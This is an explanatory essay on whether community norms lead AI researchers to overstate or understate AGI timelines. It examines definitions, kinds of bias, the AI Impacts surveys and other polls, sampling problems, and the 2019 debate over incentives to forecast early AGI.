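# Do AI researchers' community norms favour short or long AGI timelines, and what evidence would settle it?

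## What would it mean for a research community to be biased about AGI timelines?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, and an AGI timeline is a forecast of when it will exist. Published timelines differ by decades. Many come from people who work on AI or close to it, and the date they give can help or hurt a grant application, a share price or a reputation. People therefore also disagree about whether the communities that produce these forecasts skew them, and in which direction. People on both sides use "biased" to mean several different faults, and a forecast can be wrong by decades without being biased in any of these senses.

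### AGI, timelines and medians

AGI has no settled definition. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hanna and Bender (2025) quote that wording in *The Myth of AGI* and argue that the term has no precise meaning, and that its definitions mostly suit the finances of the people trying to build it. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, thinks AGI has already arrived "for many tasks", according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn't really matter*. AI Impacts surveys machine-learning researchers about a much more demanding standard, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Two people who expect the same future could give very different years for AGI if one uses OpenAI's definition and the other uses HLMI.

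In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord still thinks the concept of AGI is usable. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers cannot name the minute they walked into it, but from the valley they can sensibly plan for being inside. Studies of bias should therefore compare forecasts only when their definitions of AGI are close.

A timeline is a probability distribution over dates. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) puts the chance of AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His median, the year by which he thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, is 2034. Most reports of a timeline give only the median, which in this case would leave out the 25% chance he gives to AGI arriving by 2027 and the equal chance he gives to it arriving after 2045.

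An honest person might also name a year other than the median. Ord reproduces the probability distribution that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gives for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year is 2028, yet Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that such AI exists by then. His median is 2030, and he leaves a 10% chance that it comes after 2050. Someone with those beliefs could stress 2028 to a minister and 2050 to a pension fund without misleading either. In his Forethought essay, Ord attributes a substantial part of the public disagreement to such differences in emphasis. People worried about catastrophe talk about the early years because the stakes there are high, while cautious people talk about the later years because they are more probable, and the two groups may hold much the same distribution.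 A difference in emphasis is therefore weak evidence of a difference in belief, and even weaker evidence of bias.

### Whose norms?

A community norm is a shared expectation about which views people may voice, backed by approval for those who comply and damage to the reputations or careers of those who don't. Agreement alone is not a norm in this sense. Chemists, for example, agree about the periodic table because the evidence is good, and they would listen to a colleague who had a sound objection.

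"AI researchers" in this dispute can mean any of three communities. The machine-learning research community consists of people in universities and industry who publish in the field's main conferences and journals. Most of them work on something narrower than AGI. The frontier laboratories are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The AI safety community consists of researchers, nonprofits, funders and online forums concerned with catastrophic risk from advanced AI. It overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do most good, and with the rationalist forums, whose members discuss reasoning and forecasting.

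The communities overlap, since laboratory staff publish at the academic conferences and many safety researchers work inside the laboratories, but their prevailing opinions still seem to differ. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, recently put AGI two to three years away, as reported in Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In December 2025 he had said five to ten. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes a safety community in which many people have settled on the view that AI will automate most AI development within a few years and that systems far beyond human ability will quickly follow. Not everyone in that community expects this so soon. Ord, who has spent years on catastrophic risk, gives a median of 2038 for AI powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong.

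Whether a forecast looks like an outlier can depend on which community it is compared with. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a sceptical post written for an effective altruist audience, notes that the median forecast moves past 2045 if that audience is replaced with AI experts or proven forecasters, which makes the post's own forecast look much less unusual. The writer declines to adjust that forecast toward either group's median. Effective altruists could have a norm favouring early dates while university researchers have one favouring late dates, and evidence of one norm would not be evidence against the other.

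### Three kinds of bias, and plain error

Take an invented researcher who privately expects AGI in 2035. Asked at a conference, she says 2045. Suppose that the evidence available to her, weighed well, supports 2032, and that AGI in fact arrives in 2040. (All four are single years for simplicity; the first three stand for medians.)

| Comparison | Years | Gap | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
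| Stated against private | 2045 and 2035 | 10 | Bias in what is said |
| Private against supported by the evidence | 2035 and 2032 | 3 | Bias in what is believed |
| Private against outcome | 2035 and 2040 | 5 | Forecast error |

A researcher who expects AGI in 2035 but says 2045, perhaps because the earlier date would sound foolish to her audience, shows bias in what she says. This kind of bias can also favour early dates, for example when the audience includes investors. It can affect tone without changing the stated date. Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis has acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously, but this doesn't show that the dates he gives differ from the ones he believes.

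The three-year gap is a bias in what the researcher believes, and she is unaware of it. She may want a long career before machines can do her job, or she may have absorbed the dates her colleagues repeat. The group version of this second cause is an information cascade, in which people adopt a view because others hold it, so a hundred people who agree may provide little more evidence than the first few. Anonymity would not remove this bias, because even a sincere answer to a confidential questionnaire would include the three-year gap.

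Bias in who speaks can arise only in a group. Suppose a hundred reasonable researchers are all candid about their timelines, and half expect AGI in 2035 and half in 2055. If forty from the first half give interviews but only ten from the second do, an outsider hears from four times as many people who expect 2035 and concludes that the field expects AGI soon. This distortion can arise when people choose a field, when they decide whether to answer a survey, or when a journalist picks whom to call. It matters a good deal for the frontier laboratories, whose public timelines come largely from a few executives.

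A single norm can contribute to all three. If expecting AGI soon lowers a person's standing, some who expect it will misreport their views, some will shift their beliefs toward the more respectable date, and some will leave or keep quiet. Enough misreporting can also produce pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject a view that they wrongly think most others hold. A norm favouring long timelines could then persist in a department where hardly anyone believes AGI is far off.

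Forecast error is something else, and the invented case shows how little it has to do with bias. Her private forecast was five years too early. Her public one was five years too late, so by the outcome the insincere answer was exactly as good as the sincere one. The forecast that the evidence supported, 2032, was off by eight years and came out worst of all. The error in her public statement breaks down like this, counting lateness as positive:

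$$2045 - 2040 = (2045 - 2035) + (2035 - 2032) + (2032 - 2040) = 10 + 3 - 8$$

The first two terms are the biases. The last is the difference between the best forecast available at the time and what happened, and nobody could have avoided it. It can hide a bias by cancelling it, as it nearly does here, or make an unbiased person look biased.

Over many separate forecasts, the last term would tend to average out and a lean in one direction would start to show, but AGI will arrive at most once. Polling a thousand researchers does not help, because they all face the same arrival date and share the same luck. A surprising outcome does not settle much either. In March 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI researcher now in the US government, wrote in a personal capacity that events stood at around the 90th percentile of his timelines from 2019 and 2021. The remark appears in Wiblin's podcast episode *What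 the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded that July. An unbiased forecaster should still see an outcome that far into the tail about one time in ten.

Two of the four dates in the invented case are also hard to determine. One is her private view, though a researcher might learn it by offering her anonymity or a bet. The other, the date that the evidence supports, is harder, because competent people disagree about it, and their disagreement is the timelines debate. Anyone who claims that a community's beliefs are biased must either take a side in that debate or find a test that doesn't require taking one.

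### How "short" and "long" moved

Much of the argument about norms uses the words "short" and "long", whose meanings have shifted by more than the size of most of the biases in question. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described the shift in an essay, and the Effective Altruism Forum thread *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack* reproduces her account of the older usage. Before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, people with short timelines argued that there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within perhaps 10 or 20 years. People with long timelines replied that nothing pointed to it in the next 30. Toner recalls a 2016 post that used 8,500 words to defend a better than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036.

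On that usage, a "short" timeline in 2019 could extend to about 2039. Toner (2025), in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, found that industry leaders and traditional sceptics all put advanced AI three to twenty years away. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (January 2026), from 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit close to effective altruism, illustrates her point with Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun. Both used to think that AI able to replicate a human worker was decades away, if it came at all, and now put it about ten years away.

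Sceptics have changed what they doubt as well as the dates they expect. Williams, who calls his own position "responsible AI scepticism", accepts the direction of the change that others expect within a few years but doubts its speed and scale. His links to fellow sceptics include an interview with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Ord also uses 2045 as his example of a long timeline. In 2019, that date was 26 years away and would have fallen in the gap between the two camps.

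What counts as a short timeline has changed. In July 2026, Wiblin describes views ranging from people in the industry who think superintelligence might arrive in 2028 to people who think it is still 15, 20 or 25 years away, and he treats AGI in 2036 as a slow outcome. A researcher who predicted in 2019 that AGI would arrive in 2036 had a short timeline then, but the same prediction now counts as long. So a 2019 claim that the field looks down on short timelines can't be checked against opinion in 2026 until someone specifies what "short" meant in years.

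It is less clear how far the shift extends beyond certain circles. A commenter in the forum thread wanted Toner to add that long timelines have become short among people she knows in tech. The commenter described a room of computational physicists who laughed when asked whether AI might soon do their jobs, and said not in their lifetimes. Under Toner's own post, another reader objected that AI researchers, when surveyed, are less bullish than the public conversation. Earlier changes were also uneven. Ajeya Cotra published a forecasting report in 2020 with a median of about 2050 for transformative AI. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she wrote that she had noticed very short timelines becoming more common on the rationalist forum LessWrong and in at least some parts of the machine-learning community.

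Timelines have also moved in both directions. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the median forecast for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus was 50 years away in 2020 and had come forward to 2033 by February 2026, though 80,000 Hours has reservations about the site's definition of AGI. But during 2025 the forecast moved later by more than two years, from July 2031 to November 2033. Opinion then swung back toward early dates within weeks, and 80,000 Hours guessed in February that it had probably overshot in both directions. If so, bias in what people believe can reverse within a year, and a study's findings from one month might not hold the next.

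### The two hypotheses

Participants in a 2019 exchange on LessWrong set two accounts of these norms against each other.

One view is that people who work on AGI gain money, influence and a sense of importance when AGI is expected soon. On this view, their communities reward forecasts of short timelines, so the public hears shorter timelines than the evidence supports.

The other view is that expecting AGI soon sounds like hype to fellow researchers, who remember earlier booms and the loss of funding that followed. People who expect it would therefore name later dates or say nothing, so the public would hear longer timelines than researchers actually hold.

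The accounts conflict only if they describe the same people at the same time. A laboratory executive raising money and a junior academic seeking tenure could both skew their forecasts at the same time, but in opposite directions.

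## What do AI researchers say when they are surveyed?

If money or embarrassment makes researchers misstate their timelines, they should do so less in a confidential survey than at a conference, because investors and hiring committees won't see their individual answers. Surveys also reach researchers who would never publish a forecast. The main series of surveys of machine-learning researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has run four times since 2016.

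### The AI Impacts series

AI Impacts invites every researcher it can reach who has recently published at certain leading venues, rather than picking experts by reputation. In the first round, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), it contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, and 352 replied. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal.

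AI Impacts ran the latest round of its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account in Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

The best-known figure in each round is the date for HLMI, the point at which machines outdo human workers at every task. AI Impacts tells respondents to think about feasibility rather than adoption, to assume that science continues without major disruption, and to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. It separately asks when machines could take over every occupation. The table combines Portfolio's figures with those in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler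 and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

| Answers collected | Responses | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that all occupations are automatable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 | 104 or 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

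(Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 round and the paper gives 2060.)

The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed for six years. It then moved about 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier in the latest round. In 2016 respondents as a group put HLMI 45 years away, and by the end of 2024 they put it 18 years away.

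These dates are medians of an unusual kind. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three pairs, averages all the curves, and reads off the year in which the average reaches 50%. If $F_i(t)$ is the chance that respondent $i$ gives to HLMI by year $t$, the headline year $t^*$ is the solution of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t^*) = \frac{1}{2}$$

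So the headline year may not be one by which most respondents expect HLMI. Suppose three people give 90%, 40% and 20% to HLMI by 2047. The average is 50%, so 2047 becomes the group's date, although two of the three think HLMI probably won't arrive by then. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls. The gamma curve, which is the usual choice, always rises to 100% eventually, so a respondent who suspects that HLMI will never happen can express that doubt only as a very late date.

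The single year also doesn't show how early the averaged curve starts to rise. In the 2023 round, the curve reached 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047.

### Tasks, occupations and a gap of 56 years

The gap between the dates in the last two columns of the table is harder to explain than the trend. It was 56 years in the latest round, the smallest so far. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every occupation better too, and the two dates should be close together.

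Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they don't know what causes it. They point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included the instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted. And before respondents gave a date for all occupations, they had to give dates for four individual ones (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated and date that too. People who have just thought about a job that is especially hard to automate may well give a later date than people who have only read the phrase "every task". The gap is also much smaller at the early end. In 2023 the group reached a 10% chance in 2027 for HLMI and in 2037 for all occupations, a difference of ten years, compared with 69 years at the 50% mark.

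A second wording effect is easier to interpret because both versions of the question are about the same event. AI Impacts asks a randomly chosen half of its respondents for the year by which they would give HLMI a 10%, 50% or 90% chance, and asks the other half for the chance of HLMI within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. In 2023 the 50% point was 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second. The published figure of 24 years combines the two groups.

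In the same survey, AI Impacts also asked people how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. Extrapolating from their answers at a constant pace gave a median projection of 19 years.

It is therefore risky to say that researchers "believe" AGI will arrive in 2042. Many respondents probably had no date in mind and worked out an answer on the spot, with the wording determining which considerations came to mind first. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive.

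This is a serious problem for measuring bias, because we can tell how far a researcher's public forecast is biased only if we know her private one. The invented researcher shifted her forecast by ten years when she spoke in public, but changing the question format alone shifted real forecasts by 17 years. Researchers speaking in public use their own words and definitions, so their dates could differ from survey dates by a decade or two without any social pressure. A writer can also quote the same survey accurately to support different impressions, citing 2042 to suggest that the field expects AGI within a generation or 2098 to suggest that it is a concern for the next century.

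Comparisons over time are more reliable because AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical. Since 2022, the HLMI date has moved earlier by about 18 years and the date for all occupations by 66, so the recent shift toward earlier dates appears in answers to both questions. The results were less consistent between 2016 and 2023, when the HLMI date moved earlier but forecasts for 15 of the 18 individual tasks that AI Impacts had asked about in 2016 moved later.

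### Other polls, other definitions

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey from late 2019, between the first two AI Impacts rounds. Respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. The definition was a little looser than HLMI, since machines had to manage "every or almost every task" that humans can do now. The survey also included people who had answered in 2016, and their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076. That panel was too small for the change to be statistically significant. But it followed the same people, so a change in who answered could not explain the result, and it gives no sign that opinion was moving toward earlier dates before 2020.

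The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a learned society for the field, asked about a method rather than a date in the survey for its 2025 panel. 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. A researcher might expect scaling to fail and some new idea to succeed within a few years, so this result doesn't show that researchers have long timelines, although people often cite it as evidence that they do.

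A small poll from October 2026 suggests that some researchers think AGI is already here or at most five years away, and also think it would require a fundamental breakthrough. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to work on AI and machine learning, some of it in preprints. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks unlike those it was trained on. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five, which adds up to 66%. It also reports that 52.4% said AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. Because 66% and 52.4% add up to more than 100%, at least 18% of the sample must have given both answers.

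Some of the Cybernews answers are hard to reconcile. About 23 of the 103 respondents (22.3%) said that AGI exists, but only about 20 said that current methods are enough to reach it. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* (2026) interprets the claims that AGI already exists as a sign that researchers still disagree about the definition, which seems right. Even if Cybernews had drawn its sample at random, the 22.3% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. The poll is useful mainly because it is recent. The AI Impacts answers are nearly two years old, and a good deal has happened in AI since December 2024.

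The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of experts and compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. It surveyed both groups in April and May 2026, using a demanding definition of AGI: AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median AGI date of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

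Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the median expert gives an 80% chance. A forecaster who held exactly those two views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at

$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$$

and would get to 50% only at some later date. Someone who sets 2050 beside AI Impacts' 2042 and concludes that the two groups are eight years apart is comparing a conditional forecast with an unconditional one, on different definitions and from samples taken more than a year apart.

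The panellists also forecast whether most of them would agree that AGI exists, not whether it would exist. Commenters on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the Effective Altruism Forum's post about the panel, objected to how the institute had reported another question of this type, about the pace of progress up to 2030. The institute had presented 23% as the probability of the rapid scenario. Its report now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say that events most closely match that scenario. The distinction matters especially for a study of norms, because a forecast of what colleagues will call AGI depends partly on how fast the technology improves and partly on how reluctant they are to use the term. If claiming AGI is embarrassing in a community, its members would give later dates on such a question even if they all agreed about the technology.

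Superforecasters gave slightly earlier dates for AGI than experts did, which is the opposite of what the incentive argument might suggest. That argument holds that people who work on AGI gain from early dates and so overstate how near it is, whereas superforecasters generally have no AI career to promote. Superforecasters also gave earlier dates for a much nearer milestone, AI that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. A difference of two or three years is small, and many experts on the panel may have little to gain from an early date either. But the result does not support the idea that AI experts, as such, have inflated expectations.

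### Who answers, and who is missing

The response rate to AI Impacts' survey has fallen with every round, from 21% to 10% in the latest. A rate this low leaves plenty of room for bias in who answers. If people who expect HLMI before 2042 were twice as likely to answer as people who expect it later, an even split among respondents would mean that the later group outnumbered the earlier one two to one in the field.

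Grace and colleagues argue that the response rates are normal, citing an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26% and surveys with more than 20,000 invitations could expect about 10%. This is a fair reply to the criticism that the survey was badly run. It doesn't show that the people who answered resemble those who didn't, because a survey with a normal response rate can still be biased.

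The checks that AI Impacts ran are better evidence. Katja Grace, who led the survey, describes them in AI Impacts' methodology *FAQ*, which mostly discusses the 2023 round. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress". The team paid respondents and sent many reminders so that people with no special interest in the subject would also take part. About 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end, so it is unlikely that many left in annoyance partway through.

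The team also looked up the backgrounds of many people who had not responded. Researchers with a first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and in all three rounds up to 2023 they expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with a first degree in North America. Counting each of their answers about 1.2 times (1 divided by 0.84) to correct for this would make the combined date somewhat earlier. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate, but they were only around a tenth of those invited, so their lower response rate can't have changed the totals much.

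The more obvious worry is that people with strong opinions skew the sample. Grace concedes that members of the AI safety community are probably more likely to take part, and says that a handful of people wrote in to check that safety-minded colleagues had received their invitations. Other researchers decline because they dislike the survey. A tiny informal poll suggested that up to 10% of non-respondents might have declined for this reason, though she doubts the figure. Only 10.3% of respondents described the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines as a particular interest, so people committed to the issue cannot have been a large part of the sample.

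AI Impacts then compared answers on human extinction. Among people who had given the social impacts of such machines little or no thought, the median chance of extinction or something similarly bad was 5%, the same as in the whole sample. This is a good test of whether enthusiasts were driving that number, and it answers much of the suspicion behind headlines such as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. But it doesn't show whether the survey's timeline estimates are equally stable.

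Critics can also point out that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund financed the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Grace answers that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to bend the results to please a funder, and that the team spent much of the funding on payments meant to reduce non-response bias. The public release of the anonymised data is more reassuring, because anyone can reanalyse them.

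Staff of the frontier laboratories are the most important missing group. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks they are probably under-represented, because their employers publish less and less at the venues where it finds people to survey. If laboratory staff expect AGI sooner than other researchers do, the survey's date moves later each time a laboratory publishes less, even though nobody has changed their mind. The true shift toward early dates since 2016 could therefore be larger than the one in the table.

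Some evidence suggests that people at the laboratories expect AGI sooner, but most of it concerns their leaders. Portfolio notes that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects considerably less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories do. Hassabis's forecast of two to three years is also much earlier than 2042. But chief executives have a great deal at stake when they speak in public, and their forecasts can't substitute for confidential answers from the engineers who work for them. AI Impacts reports that respondents from both industry and academia gave a median extinction risk of at least 5% in 2023, but this doesn't show whether the two groups differ on timelines.

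Interviews do little to fill the gap in the survey evidence. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, has filmed 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic talking about the dangers of superintelligence, and has released 12 of the conversations. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (2026), Palisade says the sample is not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those who agreed were mainly those with something to say, and members of safety teams are over-represented. The interviews show what some insiders think, but almost nothing about how many others agree.

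### People who study AGI itself

A poll from 2012 and 2013 shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups when machines would reach a high level of intelligence, and their poll was a standard reference on expert opinion for some years. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that only 29 of the 170 respondents came from a list of the 100 most cited authors in AI. The largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, a speciality that most AI researchers don't belong to. The 2017 paper points out that people who choose that speciality might be predisposed to expect early success.

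They made up 42% of the sample, so if they did lean towards early dates, they would have made the combined result earlier too. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni sent a survey to a very different group, 193 fellows of the AAAI. His respondents included Geoffrey Hinton, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig, and few people would call Brooks or Norvig an AGI specialist.

A lean towards short timelines among AGI specialists could have at least three causes. People who already think AGI is near have more reason to work on it, which would create selection bias if a poll presented the specialists as AI researchers in general. Specialists may also know things that others don't, in which case the lean would not be a bias. Or, after some years in the field, they may find it hard to admit that success is decades away, as the incentive argument predicts. All three causes would produce the same answers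 on a questionnaire.

To tell them apart, we would need to know what the specialists expected before they joined. The AI Impacts surveys avoid this problem by inviting all of a venue's authors, whatever their speciality, but this gives most of the weight to people who have thought little about AGI. Neither sample is clearly better. Specialists know more than the average NeurIPS author, who may be guessing, but they also have more at stake.

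### What a confidential answer leaves open

Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys disagree a great deal, which is perhaps the most secure finding in the series. Individual forecasts for HLMI cover most of the century. The margin of error around the average narrowed between 2022 and 2023, but Grace and colleagues stress that this reflects the larger sample, not closer agreement among respondents. Whatever norms exist in the machine-learning research community, they have not produced a uniform view that researchers hold in private.

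A norm could still influence what respondents tell other people. They have little reason to lie to AI Impacts, although they have to trust it to keep their answers confidential, because it wrote to each of them by name and paid many of them. The dates they give in the survey are therefore probably close to what they privately believe, allowing for the effects of question wording. But the survey doesn't record, in comparable terms, what they tell colleagues, students and journalists.

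Sincere answers can still reflect biased beliefs. The 13-year jump between 2022 and 2023 looks like a sensible reaction to the rapid, visible improvement in language models, but an information cascade could have produced the same jump. The regional difference is also ambiguous. Researchers educated in Asia may face less ridicule for expecting AGI soon, encounter more enthusiasm for technology generally, or understand the question differently. Their answers can't show which group's view is distorted, if either is.

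Comparing junior and senior researchers gives slightly better evidence of whether people shape their answers to protect their careers. If they did, junior researchers should answer differently, because they have the most to lose. Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on how likely respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was. This is mild evidence against career pressure affecting survey answers, on a subject at least as awkward as timelines, but it doesn't show how junior researchers talk in front of the people who will decide on their next job.

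A survey like AI Impacts' also can't detect pluralistic ignorance, in which researchers misjudge what their colleagues believe, because it records only what respondents privately expect. Detecting it requires also asking respondents what they think their peers will answer, as the NLP Community Metasurvey did with natural language processing researchers.

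## Does the incentive to overstate show that short timelines are overstated?

Confidential surveys show roughly what researchers believe, but not why. In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an AI safety nonprofit), argued that people who work on AGI are under pressure to expect it soon, and she called the resulting short timelines a scam. Her targets included people who expected AGI within about 20 years and technology executives who expected it within ten.

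As historical evidence, she cited two publicly funded projects that promised a great deal and failed, the Human Brain Project and Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems. She also claimed that AI researchers punish colleagues who say the field is overpromising. Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI at the time, replied that the best evidence for her view was the a priori argument, which rests on motives alone. He thought that argument was good but limited, and that she had overstated her conclusion.

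The a priori argument would be very powerful if it worked, because it would show that timelines are too short without anyone having to look at a single forecast. It goes roughly like this:

1. The sooner people expect AGI, the more important work on AGI seems.
2. Work that seems important brings in money and status.
3. People drift towards beliefs that bring them money and status.
4. So the timelines that people working on AGI state are too short.

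Each of the first three steps is true of some people in some circumstances, but the conclusion in the fourth would not follow even if all three were true of everyone.

### Do near dates make the work seem more important?

Short timelines often make work seem more important. A nonprofit that expects a catastrophe in 2030 can make a more urgent appeal to donors than one that expects it in 2090. But researchers can also make their work seem important without a near date. One participant in the 2019 exchange pointed out that a researcher can call AGI unrealistic or very far away and still say that narrow AI, systems built for particular tasks, will have profound applications. The researcher then gets most of the benefit of seeming important without having to think about what AGI would do. For a professor who works on medical imaging, this is probably a better pitch than a forecast of AGI by 2035.

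A date can also be too near to justify a project. If AGI is two years away, a five-year research programme to prepare for it looks pointless, and so does starting a PhD. The most convenient date for a project is close enough to be exciting but far enough away for the project to finish first. That might be three years for a company raising money and fifteen for an academic institute. If the evidence supported a date earlier than the convenient one, the same incentive would push the forecast later.

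People may also have an honest reason to dwell on early dates. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt has argued that when nobody knows how soon a problem must be solved, extra work is worth more in the scenarios where the deadline comes early, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then and early contributions usually achieve more than later ones. A safety researcher who accepts this could spend most of her time planning for 2030 while thinking that 2045 is more likely. Another participant replied that people should estimate how likely each outcome is before deciding how much weight to give it. That is good advice, because someone who plans for 2030 every day could easily start to think of it as the most likely date.

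### Who gets money and status?

The second premise is hard to dispute for businesses. Scott Alexander, who objected to most of Taylor's argument, agreed that businesses are probably too optimistic about timelines, for about the reasons she gave, but he doubted that this mattered much. Most of the people he knew who were pushing short timelines worked in nonprofits, many of the people Taylor criticised were professors, and few of her readers had taken their timelines from industry. He added that one could probably find some field, such as religion, in which people are biased towards believing that AI will never happen, but learning about that bias would give people a reason to change their timelines only if they had relied on religious authorities for them.

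Taylor cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives said they expected AGI within ten years. She later told Alexander she cited it to show that the pressures towards short timelines were having large effects and weren't a niche concern. But the survey can't show how much of the executives' optimism came from those pressures. For that we would need to know what equally well-informed people with no stake in AI would have said.

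Sarah Constantin, a mathematician and writer, challenged Alexander's suggestion that nonprofits and professors are in a different position. She argued that they have even more incentive than businesses to call a new technology extremely dangerous. Think tanks and universities sell knowledge, so they become more valuable when people want their advice. Telling the public that a technology brings great opportunities and great risks, and needs expert guidance, is good advertising for them. Her point was that people outside industry have incentives to exaggerate too, and she didn't infer from this that the risks were imaginary.

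She was right to extend the premise to these groups, but the incentive she described rewards alarm, which doesn't always require an early date for AGI. A university centre that studies discrimination by hiring software can be alarmed about products already on sale. It gains nothing from short AGI timelines, and might lose some attention to organisations that work on AGI. For a nonprofit founded to prevent an AGI catastrophe, alarm is much more closely tied to early dates. "Academics and nonprofits" is therefore too broad a category to predict which way a forecast will lean.

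### Drift, lies and scams

The third premise is about how rewards change what people say. Taylor didn't claim that everyone with a short timeline was knowingly deceiving people. Alexander thought that words like "scam" and "lie" suggested knowing deception, and that she was equivocating. He wrote that if he called her a liar who was trying to scam her readers, and then explained that he only meant she probably had some bias like everyone else, he would expect her to be offended.

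Taylor answered with the example of Bernie Madoff, the American financier. She said she didn't know how conscious he was of lying, but that he ran a pyramid scheme either way. In her view, such schemes often work because the people in them avoid becoming conscious of what they are doing.

Alexander later wrote an essay against what he called "lie inflation". *Notes on Honesty* summarises his worry that if we also accuse people of lying when they honestly report the results of sloppy thinking, we can no longer talk precisely about deliberate deception, and we become more vulnerable to real liars.

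Lying and drifting leave different evidence. If an executive is lying to investors, his diary or his bets might reveal it, but if he has drifted, they would match what he says in public. Taylor's third premise is mostly about drift, so evidence that researchers are sincere can't refute it, and the premise can't support a charge of fraud. Madoff's case also differs from a timeline because an auditor could have checked whether his clients' money was where he said it was, while there are no comparable records for checking a 2019 belief about 2035.

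As with the AGI specialists in the 2012 and 2013 poll, the belief may have come before the stake in it. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews recalls a group of people he knew of in 2015 who bet their careers on AI becoming hugely important. He thought this was a pretty bad bet at the time, and now thinks he was wrong. Some of them hadn't yet moved into AI safety full-time, but Matthews describes them all as open to the idea that AI could matter enormously.

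Matthews picked this small group because its bet succeeded, so we can't use it to estimate how common this order of events is. It also doesn't rule out later drift, since someone who chose a career for good reasons in 2016 may find it hard to admit in 2026 that those reasons have weakened.

### How much is an interested witness worth?

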